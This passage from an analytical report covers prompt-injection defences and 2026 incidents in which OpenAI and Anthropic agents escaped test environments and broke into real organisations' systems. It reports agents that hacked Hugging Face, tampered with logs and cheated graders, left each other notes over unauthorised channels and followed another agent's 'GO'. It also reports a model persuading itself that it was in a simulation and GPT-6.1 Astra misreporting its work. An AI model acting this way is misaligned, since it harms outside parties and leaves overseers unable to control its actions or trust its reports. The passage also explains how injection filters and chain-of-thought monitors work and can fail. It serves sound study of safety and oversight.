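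The participants were also more worried than their slogan suggested. In the same session they said that the risks of language models were poorly understood and that they wanted to keep the models far away from weapons systems. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) takes a position between the two. Drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts, it concludes that older security practices alone can't fully address the threats from advanced AI. But the experts ranked permission frameworks for agents, a traditional security idea, third among their priorities. Several of the report's lead figures work for companies that sell AI security services, a conflict they disclose.

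### What a success rate would have to measure

Vulnerability records have no field for how often an attack works. This matters little for a buffer overrun, since the same malformed file will usually do the same thing to the same program, but a language model's answers vary, so the success rate is most of what a buyer would want to know. EchoLeak's record lists the attack's complexity as low. Ravia says the test email came up reliably enough across several topics, but he gives no percentage. The 2026 Copilot record doesn't have one either, so comparing the two records can't show whether newer models resist injection any better.

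Microsoft's defences against the injection itself all lower the chance that an attack succeeds. Spotlighting changes outside text before the model reads it, so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. The application can put markers around the text, insert a special character between all the words, or encode the whole thing. It then tells the model not to obey anything in that form. Prompt Shields is a classifier that scans text for attacks. Microsoft calls both "probabilistic" because they can't rule out a successful attack. A newer research method, TaskTracker, looks for signs of injection in the model's internal activity instead of its input and output.

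Testing such defences against a fixed list of old attacks overstates their strength, because real attackers adapt to the defences they face. Microsoft's public contest LLMail-Inject was a much better test. It let more than 800 participants attack an email system's defences, producing a dataset of over 370,000 prompts. The average success rate across all the prompts would still be misleading, since it would mix beginners' guesses with the few attacks a professional would use.

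The number of attempts matters just as much. Suppose a defence stops 99 percent of injected emails. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 different emails succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Stopping 99.9 percent would cut that to about 10 percent. But Reddy and Gujral report that over 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, and one email to each would still be expected to get through at about ten of them. Attempts aren't really independent, because the attacker learns something from each failed email, which makes success more likely. However, David C points out that defenders can also notice the failures in the logs.

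A useful test for a buyer would therefore measure the chance that attackers who can adapt succeed at least once in a stated number of attempts against the finished product with its defences switched on. Results for the bare model are less useful, and any result is of very little use without the number of attempts.

### Limiting what an injected model can do

David C mainly advises putting less effort into keeping hostile text out and more into ordinary code that constrains the system. He likes a simple rule from an online discussion involving Willison, under which a model that reads text from someone has its privileges reduced to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what a stranger may do. He says a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

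Microsoft similarly tells designers to assume that some attacks will succeed, and it treats the user's approval as the last line of defence. Copilot in Outlook, for example, can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

The most developed version is FIDES, which Microsoft added in May 2026 to its toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), every piece of content carries two labels, one marking it as trusted or untrusted and the other as public or private. The labels follow the content as the agent passes it from tool to tool.

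In a case like EchoLeak, the attacker's email would be labelled untrusted and the internal files private. Anything the model produced after reading both would carry both labels. A rule in ordinary code could then block that output from being sent to an outside address, regardless of the email's wording or its effect on the model. This is the closest thing yet to a parameterised query. The model is still just as easy to confuse, but the separation is enforced outside it, in code that engineers can test.

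Such designs need a different kind of evidence from a classifier. If the labels are correct and the rule covers every way out, the attack fails every time, so there is no success rate to measure. In EchoLeak, the second condition failed. The list of approved sites was also a fixed rule in ordinary code, and it worked as written, but one of the approved sites forwarded requests to sites that were not on the list. Microsoft is right to prefer defences with "hard guarantees", but each guarantee covers only the routes its designers thought of.

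The other thing to measure is how much useful work the system can still do. Nearly everything the email assistant reads comes from outsiders, nearly everything it stores is private, and its job is to send replies. If applied strictly, the labels would block almost every reply, and the privilege rule would leave it unable to file a message. The company would have to add exceptions or ask the customer to approve each reply. Customers soon stop reading such frequent requests, and a single approval is enough for an attack to succeed.

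## Harmful model behaviour when no attacker is involved

Two cases that came to light in July 2026 happened while a developer was measuring how well its models could hack. Neither involved a hostile outsider, unlike EchoLeak, which began with a hostile email.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of answers to the test. Three outside researchers, one of them from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined this incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude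 models gained access to the real systems of three organisations during tests that Anthropic believed were offline.

Both developers had left off safeguards their customers get, such as filters that block hacking requests, to measure everything the models could do. Anthropic concedes that this is safe only if the developer has properly contained the test.

### What standard security practices would have changed

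Most practices in the security frameworks suit a test environment as well as a product. The table lists verdicts on five of them, and any such verdict is partly guesswork.

| Practice | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the environment | In place but leaky; a stricter version would probably have prevented the harm | Wrongly set up; a correct set-up would have prevented the harm |
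| Least privilege | Would have limited it | Little difference |
| Monitoring | Would have limited it, and might have prevented the break-in | Would have limited it |
| Fix known flaws | OpenAI did so, and lost the benefit within days | No difference |
| Check suppliers | Little difference | Would probably have prevented it |

OpenAI had separated its test environment, as NIST's profile recommends, and the agents had no direct internet connection. But they needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that could fetch packages from outside, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in it. OpenAI has since removed that service from the environment. Doing so earlier would probably have stopped the July break-in. Stricter separation can still fail. On 20 September, an agent in a training run designed to be offline reached a public chatbot through another gap, according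 to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

Anthropic's failure was simpler. A misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, left the machines connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models that they had no access. Checking the connections beforehand would have revealed the mistake. Under the joint government guidelines, providers should hold suppliers to the same standards as themselves, but a company applying this advice would think first of the suppliers of its models and data and could easily overlook the one that helps run its safety tests.

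Least privilege would have helped OpenAI somewhat. Many test runs shared one credential for the package service, and agents used it to leave notes for one another without breaking into anything. OpenAI removed the credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents had found another way to post messages. Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems through basic weaknesses, so the models' own permissions mattered little once they were online.

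The evidence on monitoring is the most telling because a security tool did raise an alert. OpenAI reports in its technical account that the tool detected suspicious activity on 27 June and responders traced it to the test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems two weeks later.

OpenAI also had a better-suited tool, which checks the reasoning a model writes as it works (its "chain of thought") for signs of misconduct. OpenAI ran it on many frontier training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident.

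OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In the September escape, the alert came after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It isn't clear whether that alert counted as one of the most serious.

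Nobody at Anthropic noticed anything from April until 23 July, when the company began searching 141,006 test runs after a disclosure by OpenAI. It found six runs that had reached real organisations. In the worst incident, which spanned four of those runs, the model extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Live monitoring would have stopped this sooner. The two organisations Anthropic had contacted by the end of July hadn't noticed either.

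Fixing known flaws did the least good. When the agents' activity knocked out the package service on 4 July, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and told the software's maker. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents got back on the internet through a different flaw. The repairs had not changed the agents' reasons for attacking the service. In late May, a team inside OpenAI had seen agents leaving messages and getting online, but the leaders of the July response didn't know how much that mattered.

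### Acting outside the task

Every practice in the table limits what a model can reach or how long it can keep running. None affects whether the model tries to go beyond its task, and the security frameworks have no practice that does. Google's Rogue Actions comes closest, but its controls are for companies that build products on a model. These tests involved no product and no user who could refuse approval.

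OpenAI's agents often recognised the problem. One noted that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Some declined to take part because they thought the attack was unethical. Another decided that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. This last case closely resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from another agent rather than an attacker.

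OpenAI traces the behaviour to four habits: agents cheated to get a better score (reward hacking), persisted with tasks that looked impossible, communicated through unauthorised channels, and picked up goals from one another. Their persistence showed on their improvised message board, where 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those tasks made up only 22 percent of the test (198 of 898). Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

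Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood researcher, says in a summary of the outside review that agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the result, and even tried to tamper with logs, because they believed the scorer checked how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, and most of the agents already had the right answers, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

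Training seems to have encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that, as the run went on, agents probed their surroundings more and serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a program got access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Other tasks were accidentally impossible because they depended on files the agents couldn't reach.

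Of the findings in either case, this comes closest to the kind of root cause that Microsoft's post-mortems looked for. It suggests that engineers could check that every training task has an honest solution and that the reward doesn't favour cheating. NIST tells developers to check training data for tampering and to store reward models separately, but a reward that nobody has tampered with can still teach a model to cheat. OpenAI says it is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

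The evidence for this cause is suggestive rather than conclusive. The behaviour increased during training, but OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what happened later. The outside researchers couldn't settle the matter. They spent six days at OpenAI, which had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the first signs in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems later in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for independent investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

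Anthropic regards its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because it had told the models that they were offline and they reasonably took what they found for part of the exercise. That is fair for much of what happened, but the three models behaved quite differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real, and never stopped for that reason. Anthropic says that models in this position assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but its description of the four runs mentions that reasoning in only two.
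- Claude Mythos 5 worked out that its next step would be a real attack if it was on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026.
- An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its target had nothing to do with the test, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic itself warns against reading a trend into three uncontrolled incidents.

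Anthropic also thinks a prompt clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that such a prompt isn't always enough. It tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, in simulated environments. In some runs, the model attacked targets after AISI had told it that anything not listed was out of scope, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra made unsanctioned attacks in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

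Instructions still make a difference. In experiments OpenAI calls preliminary, it repeated its hacking test with the system prompt and surrounding software from its products, and models were up to 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. This is encouraging for the firm selling the email assistant, which controls both the prompt and the software. But even a hundredfold drop in a common mistake would leave some mailboxes deleted when thousands of customers use the product every day.

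### How developers govern behaviour

When no attacker is involved, developers deal with harmful model behaviour mainly through their policies on severe risks and through alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, which tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A capability is "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. A system with a High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a system with a Critical one also needs them during development.

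These levels measure what a model could do, not what it tends to do without being asked. OpenAI put long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards in a separate group of "research categories", for which it was still developing threat models and tests. An assistant that deletes three years of correspondence would fall well short of either level, because the harm is irreversible but not severe by OpenAI's standard.

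The framework did little to control the July tests, even though OpenAI uses tests of this kind to help decide what safeguards a model needs. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. In May 2026, the company had also published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets new laws in California and the EU. It covers released models, and OpenAI extends it to internal models only "in some cases", when they might get around oversight.

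In August OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. It isn't clear whether a new version has come out, but the company's practice has changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages: research, internal use by employees, and release. A model must pass a safety review to reach the next stage. In the research stage, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, and it now thinks frontier models should train without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of isolation, so that it finds the gaps first. For Astra, OpenAI added a compulsory alignment test before wider internal use.

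Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that early versions of leading developers' policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic has since weakened that commitment. It rewrote its policy in February 2026 around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

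Anthropic nonetheless halted training for a time after its test incidents, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). It later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. These pauses may be more useful than a written pledge that nobody keeps, but customers and regulators can't predict the next one.

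Of all these measures, alignment tests come closest to covering the email assistant, because they look at how a model handles ordinary work. But new models can easily fail in ways the tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed, during limited use inside the company, in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and gave users more control before restoring limited access. Microsoft's old feedback loop worked in a similar way, but with bans instead of tests. This approach works best against failures that resemble ones already seen.

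### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went beyond what the user had authorised, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) and the Wall Street Journal report on which that article draws. Both faults can occur without an attacker, as when an assistant empties a mailbox without asking and then gives a false account of what it did.

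When a developer cancels a launch because of how a model behaves, the decision looks much like Microsoft's Final Security Review, in which a central team could delay a product.

| | Microsoft's Final Security Review | OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A central security team, separate from the product team | OpenAI; it isn't clear which people or committee |
| On what evidence | Interviews, a second look at dismissed bugs, attempts to break in | Internal tests of honesty and of staying within authorisation |
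| Against what bar | Conditions agreed at the start; some, such as the banned functions, are public | A bar that OpenAI mentions but hasn't quantified in public |
| After a failure | Redo the earlier stages | Train further from the same base model |

The last row is the most reassuring, because more training is roughly a model's equivalent of redoing the earlier stages.

Public information about who decides is incomplete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press. In November OpenAI said that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees such determinations and that the company's Safety Advisory Group may review them, which leaves OpenAI free to decide which ones go to the group. Microsoft's review was also internal, but its product teams knew that it was compulsory and who would carry it out.

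The weakest point is the bar. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication, but outsiders can't tell how far it fell short, or whether the bar is a fixed level or the previous model's score. If it is the previous score, the bar depends heavily on GPT-6 Astra, which attacked out-of-scope targets in AISI's simulations and which OpenAI released. OpenAI may well have judged that its product safeguards made up for that tendency, and its own hundredfold figure would support that judgement, but customers have no way to check it.

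OpenAI also has to choose how much overstepping to accept for a given amount of persistence. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what Jain called "laziness", so it gave up less easily on hard tasks. Persistence is most of what customers want from an agent, but it is also one of the habits that led agents into Hugging Face. This trade-off has no real counterpart in the original SDL. Removing a buffer overrun rarely makes a program less useful, so Microsoft could aim to remove them all.

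Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed OpenAI's openness but thought that releases had become too frequent, with GPT-6 Astra less than a month old. Altman's description is probably accurate, and it is a reason for caution. A model that annoys users costs its maker money, so commercial and safety judgements agreed in this case, but they won't always.

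### Safety cases for training runs

The next day, 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for making training itself safer and presented the safety case as the goal. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. The developer makes a claim, for example that agents in a certain training run can't harm anyone outside it, and sets out the reasoning and evidence so that reviewers can challenge each step. Most of the security frameworks instead list measures without showing whether they are enough.

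The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposal, which covers only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards. It has three parts:

1. Alignment training. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, which means cleaning up the training tasks with the help of agents, human reviewers and quality checks. Graders should penalise attempts to exploit the environment.
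2. Containment. Developers should keep attacking their own isolated environments, and every service a model could touch, using versions of the model taken from partway through training.
3. Monitoring. A live system should catch as many misaligned actions as possible, alert someone on call and automatically pause the run before harm occurs. Developers should store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

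Two further recommendations aim to keep evidence about a model's behaviour reliable. Developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block progress, because good behaviour in a recognised test proves little. They should also prevent automated graders from seeing the model's chain of thought. If training punished a model for what it wrote there, the model could learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving just as badly, and monitors that depend on the reasoning would stop working. The reasoning has been very informative so far. In the July incident, OpenAI found that agents were highly explicit there about their attempts to deceive the graders.

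A safety case could have changed the July tests. OpenAI would have had to claim that its agents couldn't reach the internet, and a reviewer would have asked about the package service, the only component connected to the outside. The June alert would then have been evidence against the claim. Somebody would have needed a reason to continue the test, whereas under the ordinary process staff on call had to find a reason to stop it.

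One weakness of the method is that a case covers only the failures its writers think of, and before May few people would have included agents that leave each other notes through a software installer. The three parts are also not as independent as they look, since a model that learns to hide its reasoning weakens both the monitoring and the evidence of its alignment. Outside review also matters. In Britain's nuclear industry, a regulator assesses the operator's case, whereas OpenAI has so far described only its own reviewers and board.

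OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In November the company said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. That is quick progress if the cases resemble those in other industries, but this is hard to judge without seeing one. thezvi doubted that the September proposal would be enough but thought that full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of where developers stood.

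A shared standard may follow. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for early 2027, according to the same blogger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed around the start of December that companies should have to show adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set level of capability. All developers would then have to produce something like a safety case at the same threshold.

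The proposed thresholds would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Because perplexity measures capability, it also can't show whether a model stays within its task. The criteria for crossing the first threshold are more relevant to behaviour, because they would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model does. OpenAI has found this monitoring harder as models improve. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds or what part governments would play.
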